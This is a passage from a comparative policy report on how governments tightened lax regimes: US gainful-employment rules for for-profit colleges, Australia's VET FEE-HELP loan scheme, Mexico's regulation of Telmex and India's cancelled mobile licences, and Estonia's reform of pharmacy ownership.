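The colleges' trade association also urged members of Congress to forbid the department from spending money on the rule. When that failed, it sued. In 2012 the judge accepted that the department had authority to define gainful employment and that its debt test was reasonable. But the department could cite no expert study or industry practice for setting the repayment rate at 35%. The judge considered the repayment test essential to the rule and threw out the whole rule.

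The department did not finish a replacement rule until October 2014. The new rule survived the main lawsuits, though a 2017 ruling made it easier for cosmetology schools to appeal against the earnings figures. The department published the first results in January 2017, the last month of the Obama administration. More than 700 programmes failed, 98% of them at for-profit colleges, and a second failure would have ended those programmes' aid. The new administration released no further results. One poorly supported number had therefore delayed the reform by more than two years. Without that delay, it would probably have taken effect before the presidency changed hands.

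State attorneys general sued to make the department enforce the rule, but a judge dismissed a case by eighteen states because they lacked standing, the legal right to sue, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Tortured Path of the Gainful Employment Rule*. The colleges had standing to challenge the rule because it threatened their income. The department also depended on earnings data from the Social Security Administration, which stopped providing them after a court found in 2018 that the department had misused the data. Without the data, the department could not have run the test at that point even if its officials had wanted to.

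The rule may still have changed behaviour. PNPI cites a 2021 study that found programmes with poor results were more likely to close, or to belong to colleges that closed. Weak programmes might have closed anyway, so this is only modest evidence that the threat worked.

### How Corinthian and ITT fell

The department had more success against two of the largest chains, using powers it already had. In June 2014, after Corinthian Colleges failed to hand over records about its graduates' jobs and other matters, the department began delaying its aid payments by 21 days. Corinthian was so short of cash that it soon agreed to sell or close its campuses. The department released $16 million to keep classes running during the wind-down, and Corinthian shut its last campuses in April 2015. In August 2016 the department barred ITT Technical Institute from enrolling new students with federal aid and demanded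 much more money as security, and ITT closed within two weeks.

A college that gets most of its revenue from the government is easy to stop once officials are willing to disrupt its students' education. But the power to withhold that money was suited to acting against one company at a time, over suspected misconduct or weak finances. It gave officials no general way to deal with solvent, honest colleges whose graduates earned too little to repay their loans.

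The collapses did not produce agreement on stricter rules either. In December 2017 a House committee voted along party lines to approve a bill repealing both the gainful employment rule and the 90% revenue limit. Bobby Scott, the committee's senior Democrat, cited ITT and Corinthian in opposing it (Mother Jones, *Republicans Are Trying to Roll Back Rules That Stopped For-Profit Colleges*, 2017). The bill never became law, but the Education Department later repealed its own gainful employment rule, which it could do without Congress.

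### The 2023 rule and its day in court

The 2023 rule added the earnings comparison because a programme can leave its students with little debt without raising their wages. Cosmetology schools sued, arguing that tax records miss many of their graduates' tips and that "gainful employment" must keep its 1965 meaning, which did not involve debt ratios. They relied on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

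The schools had some reason for optimism. A court in Fort Worth with an anti-regulation reputation was hearing the case, and the administration that wrote the rule had left office. But the new Trump administration defended the rule in May 2025, which surprised some observers, according to Republic Report (2025), a website critical of the industry. In *American Association of Cosmetology Schools v. United States Department of Education* (2025), the judge upheld the rule on 2 October, reasoning that dictionaries defined "gainful" as profitable or lucrative and that Congress had given the department wide authority to write rules for student aid. A condition that Congress had left vague decades earlier could still support a demanding test. The schools announced an appeal in November, in the American Association of Career Schools' *Appeal of Gainful Employment Decision* (2025).

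### An earnings test for every college

By then Congress had passed its own test in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law of July 2025. The House had wanted colleges to share the risk of unpaid loans, but Congress instead adopted the Senate's plan, which On EdTech's *The Fundamental Flaw of Earnings Premium* calls "Gainful Employment for All".

The median graduate of an undergraduate degree programme must now earn more than the median working adult aged 25 to 34 who has only a high-school diploma. For graduate programmes, the comparison is with people who have only a bachelor's degree. The law covers degrees at public, non-profit and for-profit colleges. Before the department wrote its regulations, The Century Foundation, a think tank that favours strong rules, pointed out that the law omitted undergraduate certificate programmes, which about 1.4 million students a year attend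 with federal aid. The law also had no debt test, and failing programmes would lose loans but keep Pell Grants.

The final rule of 29 June 2026 brought undergraduate certificates under the earnings test and abolished the debt test for everyone. In its fact sheet, *Trump Administration Implements Accountability Provisions of the Working Families Tax Cuts Act* (2026), the department called the debt test redundant, partly because new limits on graduate loans would prevent the largest debts. This argument is only partly convincing, because the Century Foundation had counted 259 programmes, with about 169,000 aided students in 2022, that would pass the new law's earnings test but fail the old debt test. The typical graduate of Walden University's psychology doctorate left with $137,200 of debt and was earning $67,900 three years later.

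Under the 2026 rule, a programme that fails in two out of three consecutive years loses access to federal loans. It also loses Pell Grants if such programmes account for more than half of the college's aided students or more than half of its federal aid. A college can avoid losing the grants by withdrawing the programme from the loan scheme for at least five years after its first failure. Courses for trades that rely on tips, including some in cosmetology, get an extra year before the test applies. The student advocacy group TICAS said in *Department of Education’s Final Regulation Weakens Minimum Earnings Standard* (2026) that the department had "significantly watered down" the rule.

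For-profit colleges do better under the new rule, *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026), than they would have done under the 2023 rule. In it, the department estimates that the share of for-profit students in failing programmes falls from 29.9% under the old rule to 18.0%, mainly because the new test measures earnings a year later and leaves out graduates who are not working. At private non-profit colleges, the share of aid going to failing programmes rises from 0.8% to 3.9%. The change will cost taxpayers about $10.3 billion over ten years, most of it in Pell Grants that the old rule would have cut off.

 

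Applying the new rule to every college probably reduced the for-profit industry's opposition. Burke (2019) told a House committee that earlier rules unfairly singled out for-profit colleges. Their trade association, CECU (2026), called the proposed rule a "dramatic improvement" and welcomed its application to all sectors. Negotiators from every type of college objected to the draft of the previous rule in 2022, but the committee that negotiated the new one reached consensus in January 2026.

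But the new test was also easier for for-profit colleges to pass, so their support may have had little to do with equal treatment. By 2026 Congress had settled the main question, leaving the negotiators only the details. The original vote is hard to interpret too, because few members would have based their vote on a huge tax bill on its college test. Equal treatment has also given the industry a new argument. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) cites the universal test in support of a bill to repeal the 90% revenue limit, which applies only to for-profit colleges.

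### Australia's loan boom

Australia's VET FEE-HELP scheme, which began in 2008, lent students the fees for vocational diplomas. The government paid the college directly, and students repaid the loan once their income passed a threshold. At first, a diploma qualified only if it counted towards a higher-education qualification, which acted as a check on its standard. Few colleges or students joined. In 2012 the government removed that condition nationwide, after Victoria had tried the scheme without it.

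VET FEE-HELP loans rose from A$325 million in 2012 to A$2.9 billion in 2015. Over the same period, the number of students grew from about 55,000 to more than 272,000, according to the Australian Department of Education and Training's *VET FEE-HELP*, an answer to a Senate question. Average fees rose from A$4,060 in 2009 to about A$14,000 in 2015. Students paid nothing when they enrolled, so they had little reason to compare prices. One college charged A$5,492 for a graphic design diploma, while another charged A$59,860.

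The Australian government had received warnings. The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the VET FEE-HELP Scheme* (2016) describes a 2012 official assessment that reported complaints about recruiters targeting people with intellectual disabilities or offering gifts for enrolling. The assessment recommended phasing in changes to the scheme over three years and strengthening the safeguards. The government did not phase in the changes, and the safeguards remained inadequate. So ignorance of the harm, the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, explains little here.

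The department paid colleges in advance, based on their own estimates of enrolment, and had little information about the students. It shared little with the training and consumer regulators, and said it did not realise how serious the problems were until late 2014. Later surveys at the colleges that most worried officials found that about a quarter of enrolments were for people who did not know they had enrolled or taken out a loan. The government's actuary estimated that A$1.2 billion of improperly issued loans from 2014 and 2015 would never be repaid. Another A$1.0 billion was unlikely to be repaid, mostly because the borrowers would not earn enough.

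The Australian government banned gifts to new students in April 2015, restricted marketing in July and froze loan amounts at 2015 levels from January 2016. The consumer regulator took several colleges to court. In October 2016 the minister announced that the student loan scheme would end, and parliament passed a replacement on 1 December.

The new scheme, VET Student Loans, capped most loans at A$5,000, A$10,000 or A$15,000, depending on the cost of the course. It paid colleges in arrears, banned brokers and limited loans to approved courses. Private colleges had to apply again, and officials considered their completion rates, graduates' employment and past performance. Making them reapply mattered because under the old scheme a college that broke the rules did not necessarily lose its right to payment. With a new scheme, the government could choose which colleges to admit instead of expelling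 them one by one.

The Australian National Audit Office later found the new design largely effective. By June 2018 there were 180 approved providers, down from 282 under the old scheme two years earlier. The department had expected some colleges to close but had not estimated how many. Average fees fell for the most popular courses. Lending fell much further than planned, to A$344 million in the first eighteen months, or 8% of the two-year limit, and the department could not explain why.

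### The colleges' case

For-profit colleges argue that they teach people whom other colleges turn away or serve badly, such as older workers and students with poor school records. If so, low average earnings may reflect the students' circumstances as well as the teaching. CECU objects that the US earnings test ignores regional wages, part-time work and unreported tips. It also argues that public subsidies hide the cost of programmes at public colleges.

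The effect on access depends on where students go when a programme closes. The Century Foundation projected that certificate students would earn about $9,500 more a year if they moved from failing programmes to passing ones. But the US Department of Education found that only about half of ITT's students enrolled elsewhere after it closed. Of the associate's degree students who re-enrolled, 45% chose public colleges and 41% chose other for-profit colleges. The projected gain therefore applies to perhaps half of students after a sudden closure. The others avoid further debt but may never finish a qualification.

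Australia's experience supports both sides. Disadvantaged students joined the old scheme especially quickly, which was one of its aims, but many had been misled, and completion rates were low. Lending fell steeply after 2016, and the auditors asked the department to find out whether this was because the new scheme kept out bad colleges or because it also shut out students who would have benefited.

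### Why Australia moved faster

In both countries students and taxpayers shared the losses, but the Australian losses were easier to see. They came from one scheme over a few years, and appeared in the budget as a cost far above the forecast. American losses were spread across a federal loan portfolio that covers every kind of college and now totals $1.7 trillion. But making losses visible did not guarantee action. The US department published the $10.3 billion cost of its 2026 rule and went ahead with it anyway.

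The Australian government could also change the law quickly, and it replaced the scheme within two months of announcing the plan despite lacking a Senate majority. In the United States, Congress neither blocked the gainful employment rule nor wrote it into law until 2025. That left the rule to the department, whose leadership changed with the presidency. A future administration will find it harder to abandon the new earnings test, because repealing it would take an act of Congress.

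American courts mostly delayed the rules rather than blocking them. Judges upheld the department's authority each time and struck down only the 2011 rule completely. In Australia's most prominent cases, the consumer regulator sued colleges, rather than colleges suing the government. The difference is probably partly due to the method of reform, since a department that interprets an old phrase broadly invites more legal challenges than a parliament that ends a scheme.

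The effect of the industry's age is harder to assess. Australia's industry was younger but grew faster, which could have made it more difficult to curb. Australian lending roughly doubled every year between 2012 and 2015, while American for-profit enrolment took about six years to double. But Australia's loan-funded colleges had been receiving this new revenue for only a few years, while American chains had decades of federal aid behind them, along with wealthy investors and experienced lobbyists. Australian colleges were also divided. Their representative bodies complained that dishonest providers were damaging the reputation of the rest, so the honest ones had a reason to accept stricter rules.

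## What happened when Mexico and India tried to correct generous telecoms licences?

A government can stop a college by withholding student aid, but a telephone company is harder to stop. Its revenue comes from customers who need the service every day, and its rivals may need its network to reach their own customers. Mexico privatised Telmex, its national telephone company, on very favourable terms in 1990 and took more than twenty years to impose strict rules on it. India issued 122 cheap mobile licences in 2008, and its Supreme Court cancelled them four years later.

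### The terms on which Mexico sold Telmex

The Mexican conglomerate Grupo Carso bought control of Telmex with Southwestern Bell and France Télécom in December 1990. According to *Barriers to Entry in Mexican Telecommunications* (Sokol, 2001), they paid $1.757 billion for shares that made up 20.4% of the company but carried 51% of the votes. Telmex received a monopoly on long-distance calls until August 1996 and, in return, accepted price limits and targets for investment and new lines. Competitors began operating in January 1997.

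Only the communications ministry enforced these terms. Mexico had no telecoms regulator until 1996, when a presidential decree created Cofetel and left it under the ministry's control. On many questions, Cofetel could only give the ministry an opinion.

Roger Noll, a Stanford economist who wrote a chapter of Levy and Walton's *No Growth without Equity* (2009), argued against the monopoly at the time. He recalls its supporters arguing that investors would pay more for a monopoly, that a monopoly could afford to serve poor and remote areas, and that only a protected company would commit to heavy investment. Noll accepts the first argument but thinks the third is wrong, because an unregulated monopolist earns more by charging high prices to fewer customers. In 1998 more than a third of Telmex's revenue was operating profit, and it invested a smaller share of its revenue than any of the large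 British and American companies he compared it with.

Telmex improved under private ownership. Mexico had 6.4 million fixed lines in 1990 and 18.9 million in 2005. But by then Mexico had the lowest telephone penetration, counting fixed and mobile together, of 13 countries at a similar stage of development.

Sokol thinks the government's main aim was to raise money. It could have split Telmex in two, since Mexico had once had two telephone companies, but a single monopoly was worth more. The government also kept selling its remaining shares until 1994, so strict rules in those years would have reduced its proceeds. The last 1.5% of the company sold for $550 million, or about $370 million for each 1%, compared with $86 million for each 1% in the original sale. Share prices can rise for many reasons, but the later buyers had presumably paid for some of the expected monopoly profits, as buyers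 of taxi licences do in Tullock's account.

Telmex is therefore an imperfect example of a permissive regime. The government closed entry to the market, which is the opposite of lax licensing, but it only loosely controlled how the one licensed company treated its customers and, later, its rivals. The case is useful mainly as evidence about tightening rules on an entrenched company.

### How the amparo stopped the regulators

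An amparo is a suit asking a Mexican federal court to protect a person or company from an official act. It protects individual liberties, and companies also use it to challenge regulators. *OECD Review of Telecommunication Policy and Regulation in Mexico* (Wyckoff, 2012) explains how amparos worked in telecoms. Wyckoff was a director at the OECD, which reviews the policies of its mostly rich member countries.

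The regulator issues an order, for instance to cut the fee an incumbent charges rivals for connecting their calls. The company then files an amparo, or many of them. A judge may suspend the order until a court decides the case, which can take years, and the company meanwhile carries on as before.

If the order cut the fee from 10 cents a minute to 6, and rivals bought two billion minutes a year, each year the order was suspended would be worth $80 million to the incumbent. A four-year case would bring in $320 million even if the incumbent lost, unless the court made it repay the money. The rivals would lose the same amount, and a young company might not survive that long.

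The most damaging case began in 1997, when the competition commission, Cofeco, found that Telmex had substantial power in five telephone markets. The telecoms regulator, Cofetel, needed such a finding before it could impose special duties on a dominant company. Telmex began filing amparos (constitutional challenges) in August 1998, and after a decade of litigation the court ruled against Cofeco (OECD, 2012). In 2009 Cofetel tried again with connection rules for every operator. Telmex obtained a suspension, and the case was still open in late 2011.

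Some of the weakness came from the authorities. Cofetel had calculated connection fees with a cost model it kept secret from the companies, which gave them good grounds to sue. Splitting decisions between two bodies gave companies two decisions to challenge. Operators also filed criminal and administrative complaints against individual commissioners, which must have made officials more hesitant to sign orders.

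The courts refused at least 74 of the 94 amparo suits that the OECD counted against decisions by Cofetel, Mexico's telecoms regulator, for 2010 and 2011. But a company could file in almost any court in the country, and one successful suit in a hundred could halt a whole process. Most other OECD countries leave a regulator's order in force until a court overturns it, and the OECD found that this greatly reduced baseless appeals. Mexico's Supreme Court adopted the same rule for connection fees in May 2011.

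América Móvil, the parent company of Telmex and the mobile operator Telcel, paid for Sidak's *The OECD's Proposal to Cartelize Mexican Telecommunications*, which defended the old system. Sidak argued that courts had often found Cofetel's orders unlawful, and that weakening the amparo would leave Cofetel accountable to nobody. The second point goes too far, since judges could still have struck down Cofetel's orders. But an unlawful price cut that stays in force for years harms the company. The OECD replied that a court could make its final ruling retroactive, but a court does not have to do so, as Telcel later discovered.

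### Did powerful owners win more often?

In another chapter of the Levy and Walton volume, Guerrero, López-Calva and Walton try to measure the advantage. They collected 612 decisions that the competition commission made between 1998 and 2004 on monopolistic practices. They then compared outcomes for companies that belonged to Mexican billionaires on the *Forbes* list with outcomes for other companies, allowing for company size, industry and year.

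The commission was about 30 percentage points more likely to find against a billionaire's company than against other companies. A billionaire's company was also about 3.7 percentage points more likely to obtain an amparo blocking the finding. That gap is small in absolute terms but large relative to other companies' chance of about 2%. Companies used amparos to block 39 findings, and the courts eventually decided in the company's favour in 12 of these cases. In the others, the main benefit may have been delay.

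The comparison cannot show that wealth swayed any judge. Billionaires' companies may have hired better lawyers, had stronger cases or had more at stake. The comparison also does not assess who deserved to win. There were so few amparos that a handful of different rulings would change the result.

Cofetel had less independence than the competition commission. In the same study, billionaires' companies were less likely than others to have Cofetel reject a request for a concession or recommend a penalty against them. The competition commission was harder on powerful companies, which suggests that a regulator's independence matters, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the two bodies handled different kinds of case.

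### What did weak competition cost Mexicans?

The best-known estimate of the loss to Mexican consumers is $129.2 billion between 2005 and 2009, or about 1.8% of Mexico's GDP each year. It comes from *Estimation of Loss in Consumer Surplus Resulting from Excessive Pricing* (Stryszowska, 2012), a working paper for the OECD. The figure is for lost consumer surplus, which is the difference between the most that customers would pay for something and what they do pay. Stryszowska used data from OECD countries to estimate what Mexico's prices and subscriptions for fixed lines, mobile phones and broadband would have been if its markets had been as competitive as the OECD average. She converted the amounts at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in the cost of living.

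High prices hurt both subscribers and people who would subscribe if the price were lower. Suppose a subscription costs $30 a month and would cost $20 with more competition. Ten million subscribers each lose $10, or $100 million a month in total. Another two million people would have subscribed at $20 but not at $30. If they value the service at $25 on average, they lose $5 each, or $10 million in total. The combined loss is $110 million a month.

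The result depends on an accurate estimate of the competitive price. América Móvil commissioned a reply from Hausman and Ros, *Correcting the OECD's Erroneous Assessment of Telecomunications Competition in Mexico*, in which they argued that the comparison was badly wrong. Mexico was the poorest member of the OECD, with income per person of $7,852 against an average of about $35,000, but Stryszowska's model of demand did not include income. Low incomes, rather than high prices, might have explained why fewer Mexicans had phones. The OECD also refused to release its data. Hausman and Ros compared Mexico with countries closer to it in income and concluded that its prices were lower than expected and that mobile customers had *gained* at least $4 billion in 2011.

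Noll (2013), in *Evaluación de las políticas de telecomunicaciones en México*, agreed that the model should have included income and that similar countries make a better comparison. But he noted that even in Hausman and Ros's own group of 17 countries, Mexico had the fewest mobile phones per person and, by a wide margin, the fewest phones overall. They had called this normal because Mexico fell within the range they expected from the group's variation. For fixed lines, that range ran from zero to 55 per 100 people, so the same test would have found no difference between the Democratic Republic of Congo and the United States.

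Neither side was fully independent. Cofetel had asked for the OECD's review, which recommended giving Cofetel more power, and Noll had advised both the OECD and the World Bank. The $129.2 billion figure depends too heavily on one doubtful comparison to be taken literally. There is much stronger evidence that Mexicans had fewer phones than people in countries of similar wealth, and several earlier academic studies had also blamed weak competition and regulation.

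### The 2013 constitutional reform

Pressure on América Móvil was already growing. In April 2011 Cofeco fined Telcel about $925 million for anticompetitive pricing, then dropped the fine a year later when Telcel agreed to change its practices, according to Oxford Business Group's *Mexico*. The agreement settled that dispute without changing the legal system.

The larger change came from a political bargain. In December 2012, the day after Enrique Peña Nieto became president, the government and the main parties announced a joint programme of reforms called the Pact for Mexico. The pact gave them the two-thirds majority in both chambers needed to amend the constitution, and a majority of state legislatures also approved the amendment. Álvarez, a former Cofetel commissioner, complains in *Mexican Telecom Reform* that Congress passed the reform with hardly any real debate. The speed may have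 helped the reform pass, because the companies had less time to win over individual legislators.

The amendment of June 2013 replaced Cofetel with the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), which was independent of both the president and Congress. Companies could still challenge its orders by amparo, but judges could no longer suspend the orders while the case went on. The amendment also created the category of "preponderant" company, one with more than half of the telecoms or broadcasting sector. That share was far easier to prove than market power in five separate markets, which Telmex had disputed for ten years.

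In March 2014 the IFT declared América Móvil, which had 67.7% of fixed and 70.1% of mobile telephony, preponderant. The IFT ordered it to charge rivals less for using its network than they could charge it for using theirs. In July Congress went further and banned América Móvil from charging rivals for completing their calls to its customers, though rivals could still charge América Móvil. AT&T entered the market within months by buying two smaller mobile companies.

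Telcel sued in September 2014. Under the old system a judge might have suspended the ban, but now it stayed in force for nearly three years. In August 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not set the charge, because the constitution gave that power to the IFT. Álvarez, in *Mexico's Telecommunications Reform and the Role of the Supreme Court*, calls the decision mixed, because Telcel could charge again at a rate the IFT would choose but could not recover the fees it had lost since 2014. Delay now hurt the incumbent instead of its rivals. Telcel had lost those fees under a rule that the court found unconstitutional, which is the danger Sidak had warned about.

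In a follow-up review, the OECD (2017) reported that calls and data had become cheaper in Mexico and that more than 50 million additional people had subscribed to mobile broadband. Smartphones were spreading everywhere, so not all of the new subscriptions were due to the reform. Telcel's share of the mobile market also fell, to 54.9% at the end of 2024. Judged by whether the incumbent's conduct and position changed, the reform worked for about a decade, although América Móvil always kept more than half of the mobile market.

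### The end of the independent regulator

Constitutional status gave the regulator less protection than it had seemed to. In late 2024 a new governing coalition with its own two-thirds majority amended the constitution to abolish the IFT and several other autonomous bodies. A law of July 2025 created the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission (CRT) within the executive branch, and a new antitrust commission, the CNA, took over competition cases. Some of the abolished bodies had nothing to do with telecoms, so the amendment is hard to attribute to América Móvil's lobbying.

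The rules for dominant companies became less certain. AT&T told the CRT that the new law had changed duties previously imposed on Telcel (Gutiérrez, 2026, *AT&T pide a la CRT reglas que eviten mayor concentración de Telcel*). In November 2026, the regulation of preponderant companies was still pending at both new bodies (Martínez, 2026, *Regulación de preponderancia en telecomunicaciones es tema pendiente*).

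Telcel's share of the mobile market had meanwhile risen to 59.1%, according to *Telcel se acerca otra vez al 60% del mercado móvil* (Gutiérrez, 2026). Telcel had 81.8 million mobile subscribers in September 2026, 3% fewer than a year earlier, but its average monthly revenue per subscriber rose from 186 to 196 pesos (TeleSemana, *Telcel y Telmex elevan 5,6% los ingresos de su operación en México*, 2026). Mexico as a whole lost 7.4 million mobile lines during the year (El Financiero, *Menos líneas y ventas de Movistar y AT&T rediseñan al sector*, 2026), so Telcel's rivals must have shrunk faster for its share to rise.

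Two of those rivals are leaving. Telefónica is selling its Mexican business, and AT&T has agreed to sell its to Televisa for $2 billion, according to Gutiérrez (2026), in *Telcel apunta a ser el único interesado en la licitación de espectro*. Televisa is Mexico's largest broadcaster and was also a target of the 2013 reform.

It is too early to conclude that the CRT favours América Móvil. For its first auction of radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry mobile calls and data, it capped each company's holdings at a level that would restrict both Telcel and AT&T but leave room for Televisa (Gutiérrez (2026), in *La licitación de la CRT genera dudas*). The foreign companies may also have left for financial reasons, so the timing doesn't prove that the loss of the IFT drove them out. Still, the 2013 reform relied on strong competitors and a strong regulator, and Mexico is losing both.

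### India's cancelled licences

In January 2008 India's telecoms ministry issued new mobile licences, each with a starting allotment of spectrum, at a price set in 2001. A licence for the whole country cost 16.6 billion rupees, about $420 million at the time, although the mobile market had grown enormously since then. The ministry had said it would process applications in the order they arrived. But it retroactively moved the application cut-off several days earlier, and then gave priority to whoever met the payment conditions first. On 10 January it gave applicants a few hours to collect their letters and pay, and some arrived with bank drafts already prepared.

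Several winners had little or no experience in telecoms. Some soon brought in foreign partners, including Norway's Telenor and Etisalat of the United Arab Emirates, at valuations several times what the licences had cost. In 2010 India's Comptroller and Auditor General estimated that the state may have lost up to 1.76 trillion rupees, about $39 billion. For that estimate, he assumed the spectrum was worth as much as the more advanced 3G spectrum auctioned that year. His other methods gave less than half as much.

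Campaigners and an opposition politician took the matter to the Supreme Court. On 2 February 2012, in *Centre for Public Interest Litigation v. Union of India*, the court held that the allocation process had been arbitrary and unconstitutional. It cancelled all 122 licences, told the government to auction the spectrum, and gave the companies four months to wind down, which it later extended. A criminal court acquitted the former minister and his co-defendants in 2017. The acquittals did not revive the licences, because the Supreme Court's ruling concerned how the ministry had allocated them and did not depend on proof of bribery.

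The cancellation was expensive for investors who had arrived after the allocation. Telenor wrote off its Indian investment, bought spectrum again in part of the country and eventually left. Etisalat and Bahrain's Batelco left much sooner. The government's auction in November 2012 also raised only about 94 billion rupees, roughly a third of its target.

Competition probably suffered as well. Most of the cancelled licences belonged to newcomers, though Idea and Tata, two established operators, also lost some. The largest companies kept the older licences their businesses depended on. By 2018 three private companies had most of the market, but the main reason was a price war that began when Jio, a well-financed newcomer, entered in 2016. Many of the companies licensed in 2008 were weak and might have failed anyway.

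### Why the young licences were easier to cancel

An Indian court could deal with the licences in one judgment because the licensees had been in business for less than four years and their customers could move to an older operator and keep their numbers. In Mexico in the 1990s, Telmex controlled about 90% of the local lines that connect homes and offices to the network, so the government could not close it. The government had to change the company's behaviour while keeping it running, which required a regulator to set fees, check compliance and defend its orders year after year.

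The legal positions were also very different. India's ministry had rigged the queue for licences, so the court could cancel them without deciding how a mobile market ought to work. Telmex's monopoly was generous but valid, so nobody could undo it on similar grounds. If the ministry had issued the same cheap licences through a fair and open process, the companies would have had a much stronger case for keeping them.

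Coate and Morris's model would predict a hard fight in India, because the foreign partners had spent large sums they could not recover. They did fight, but their money and political contacts helped them less in court than they would have in a ministry or parliament. India's older operators also stood to gain from having fewer rivals, whereas in Mexico the strongest company in the market had the most to lose.

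The Indian companies were also easy to replace, held defective licences and had powerful competitors, so age alone does not explain the contrast. A young company without those weaknesses could be much harder to dislodge. India's cancellation was also narrower than the reform Mexico attempted. It took spectrum back from companies that should not have received it so cheaply, but placed no new duties on the operators that already dominated the market.

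## What happened when countries tried to take pharmacies back from chains?

India's Supreme Court could cancel a mobile licence because another operator would serve the customers. Forcing chains out of pharmacies is harder because governments usually want every shop to stay open under a new owner. Estonia and Hungary ordered chains to sell to pharmacists. The US state of Arkansas told the companies that manage drug insurance to give up their pharmacies.

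### What a pharmacy licence controls

*Restrictions to Pharmacy Ownership and Vertical Integration in Estonia* (Gross and Volmer, 2016) describes ownership and location rules that European countries combine in different ways. Ownership rules may reserve pharmacies for pharmacists, limit how many one person can own, or exclude wholesalers, manufacturers and prescribing doctors. Location rules determine where a new pharmacy may open, usually based on the number of residents or the distance to the nearest pharmacy. Germany, Spain and Finland reserve ownership for pharmacists, while Ireland, the Netherlands and Norway have mostly left ownership and location to the market.

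A location rule protects existing pharmacies from new competitors, whoever owns them, while an ownership rule keeps out investors. When a country drops its ownership rule, drug wholesalers are often the first to buy. *Impact of pharmacy deregulation and regulation in European countries* (Vogler, Arts and Sandberger, 2012) compared nine countries and found that wholesalers owned most of the pharmacy chains in the deregulated countries. A wholesaler that owns pharmacies, a form of vertical integration, has guaranteed customers, and rival wholesalers have few independent pharmacies left to supply.

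There is a reasonable case for such chains. They can pay for new shops and software that a single pharmacist could not, and they buy in bulk. A combined company may also charge less than a separate wholesaler and pharmacy, which each add a margin without considering how this reduces the other's sales. Estonia's chains told Gross and Volmer that their ties to wholesalers made discounts possible. In 2015 the Estonian Competition Authority asked for the new ownership rules to be repealed, according to The Baltic Course's *Estonian regulator* (2015). It had seen no evidence that chain pharmacies gave worse service, and it thought the chains were best able to expand and compete.

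The opposing case is that a pharmacist who works for a drug seller is under pressure to sell, and that closed supply chains keep new wholesalers out. Vogler and colleagues found that deregulation brought more pharmacies, but mainly in cities, and that the prices of non-prescription medicines did not fall. Denmark's pharmacy association, whose members benefit from strict rules, paid for the study. The study's finding that service quality was adequate in every country it covered, including the deregulated ones, is more persuasive because it didn't help the sponsor.

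### How Estonia's wholesalers built their chains

Estonia began privatising its pharmacies in 1991, and from 1996 people other than pharmacists could own them. Wholesalers started building chains soon afterwards. The country had about 250 pharmacies in 1993 and 476 in 2015, by which time about 90% belonged to a chain or partnered with one.

In 2006 Estonia's parliament restricted the opening of new pharmacies, partly to encourage them to open outside the cities. Rural pharmacies kept closing anyway. The Chancellor of Justice, who checks laws against the constitution, asked the Supreme Court (Riigikohus) to strike down the limits. The Chancellor argued that the limits had created a "market lock" at two levels (Riigikohus, *Constitutional judgment 3-4-1-2-13*, 2013). No one could open a pharmacy where there was enough demand to support it, and no new wholesaler could grow, because two wholesalers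 already supplied most existing pharmacies.

The court struck down the limits in December 2013, by 13 votes to 4. According to Postimees' *Supreme Court cancels limit on opening pharmacies*, the two leading wholesalers, Magnum and Tamro, had fought to keep the limits, and so had the pharmacists' associations. Stigler would have expected incumbents to defend such a rule.

Parliament responded by restoring a similar limit for one year. The court struck that down too in December 2014, and refused parliament's request for more time because lawmakers had already had almost two years to write a better law (Riigikohus (2014)). Both rulings concerned where a pharmacy could open and left parliament free to decide who could own one.

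### Five years to sell

Parliament had already begun to do so. In May 2014 it barred wholesalers from owning pharmacies, and in February 2015 it required a pharmacist to own more than half of each pharmacy business. It also limited each owner to four pharmacies in the larger towns. New pharmacies had to comply almost immediately, but existing ones had until 1 April 2020.

Gross and Volmer surveyed 40 industry organisations in May 2015, five years before the deadline, and only 16 replied. Respondents on both sides wanted to know how pharmacists would pay for the shops, which was the main practical problem. Some suggested a gradual transition of seven to ten years.

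The chains mostly waited. In autumn 2019, members of the governing coalition circulated a draft law that would have removed every major restriction. This was more than the chains had requested, since they had asked only to keep their existing pharmacies while pharmacists opened the new ones. Postimees' *New pharmacy reform plan full of wholesalers’ talking points* reports that Liina Pääru, a pharmacist, had tried several times to buy a pharmacy, and that one owner was willing to talk but broke off contact once people began to discuss cancelling the reform.

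In December 2019, about 200 Estonian pharmacies met the new ownership rules and about 300 did not. Those 300 became the best argument for repeal, because the law would close them in April if nobody bought them. The chains refused to sell, which made the deadline look impossible to meet. Tanel Kiik, the minister of social affairs, compared their behaviour to a game of poker in *Social affairs minister*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. He wanted to replace the deadline with a series of interim ones, but could not persuade the rest of the coalition.

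The chains' association warned that more than half of Estonia's pharmacies could close, which the ministry called misleading. The Baltic Times' *Estonian ministry* notes that Magnum's owner also owned the news agency BNS. Tamro's regional head said in ERR's *Pharmacy chains* that forcing out the Lithuanian and German investors would damage Estonia's reputation and lead to legal costs.

Estonia's parliament rejected the repeal bill in December 2019 by 50 votes to 46. The Centre Party, which led the government, was divided and let its members vote freely. Seven of them voted against the bill, but Postimees' *Coalition stumbles twice* attributes the defeat mainly to the opposition Reform Party, which surprised the government by voting as a bloc. The next afternoon, the four big chains closed their pharmacies in protest (ERR's *Chain pharmacies across Estonia close for rest of day in protest*).

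A second repeal bill failed in February 2020, by 46 votes to 42. Finance minister Martin Helme, whose party had proposed it, claimed that about ten members of the opposition Reform Party would have supported it in a free vote (Postimees' *EKRE pharmacy reform changes fail*). The claim is plausible, because the Reform Party had introduced a partly similar bill in 2018. The pharmacy reform therefore survived partly because an opposition party wanted to defeat the government. Scattered consumers had played little visible part, as Olson's theory would predict.

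### How control survived the change of owner

The expected mass closures did not happen. Six months after the deadline, Kiik reported that almost every town and village had kept its service, and Estonia still had 476 pharmacies in 2023. One reason is that the wholesalers stayed involved. In February 2020 Magnum said it would transfer its 78 Apotheka pharmacies to pharmacists, sublet the premises to them and sign them up as franchisees. "This is not a new model for us," its retail manager said in ERR's *Pharmacy reform may not introduce desired competition to drug market*.

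*Apteegireformi järelmid* (2024), by Estonia's Competition Authority (Konkurentsiamet), describes the results of the country's pharmacy reform in detail. The authority surveyed 42 pharmacies, 36 of them franchises, and examined contracts among the pharmacies, franchisors and wholesalers.

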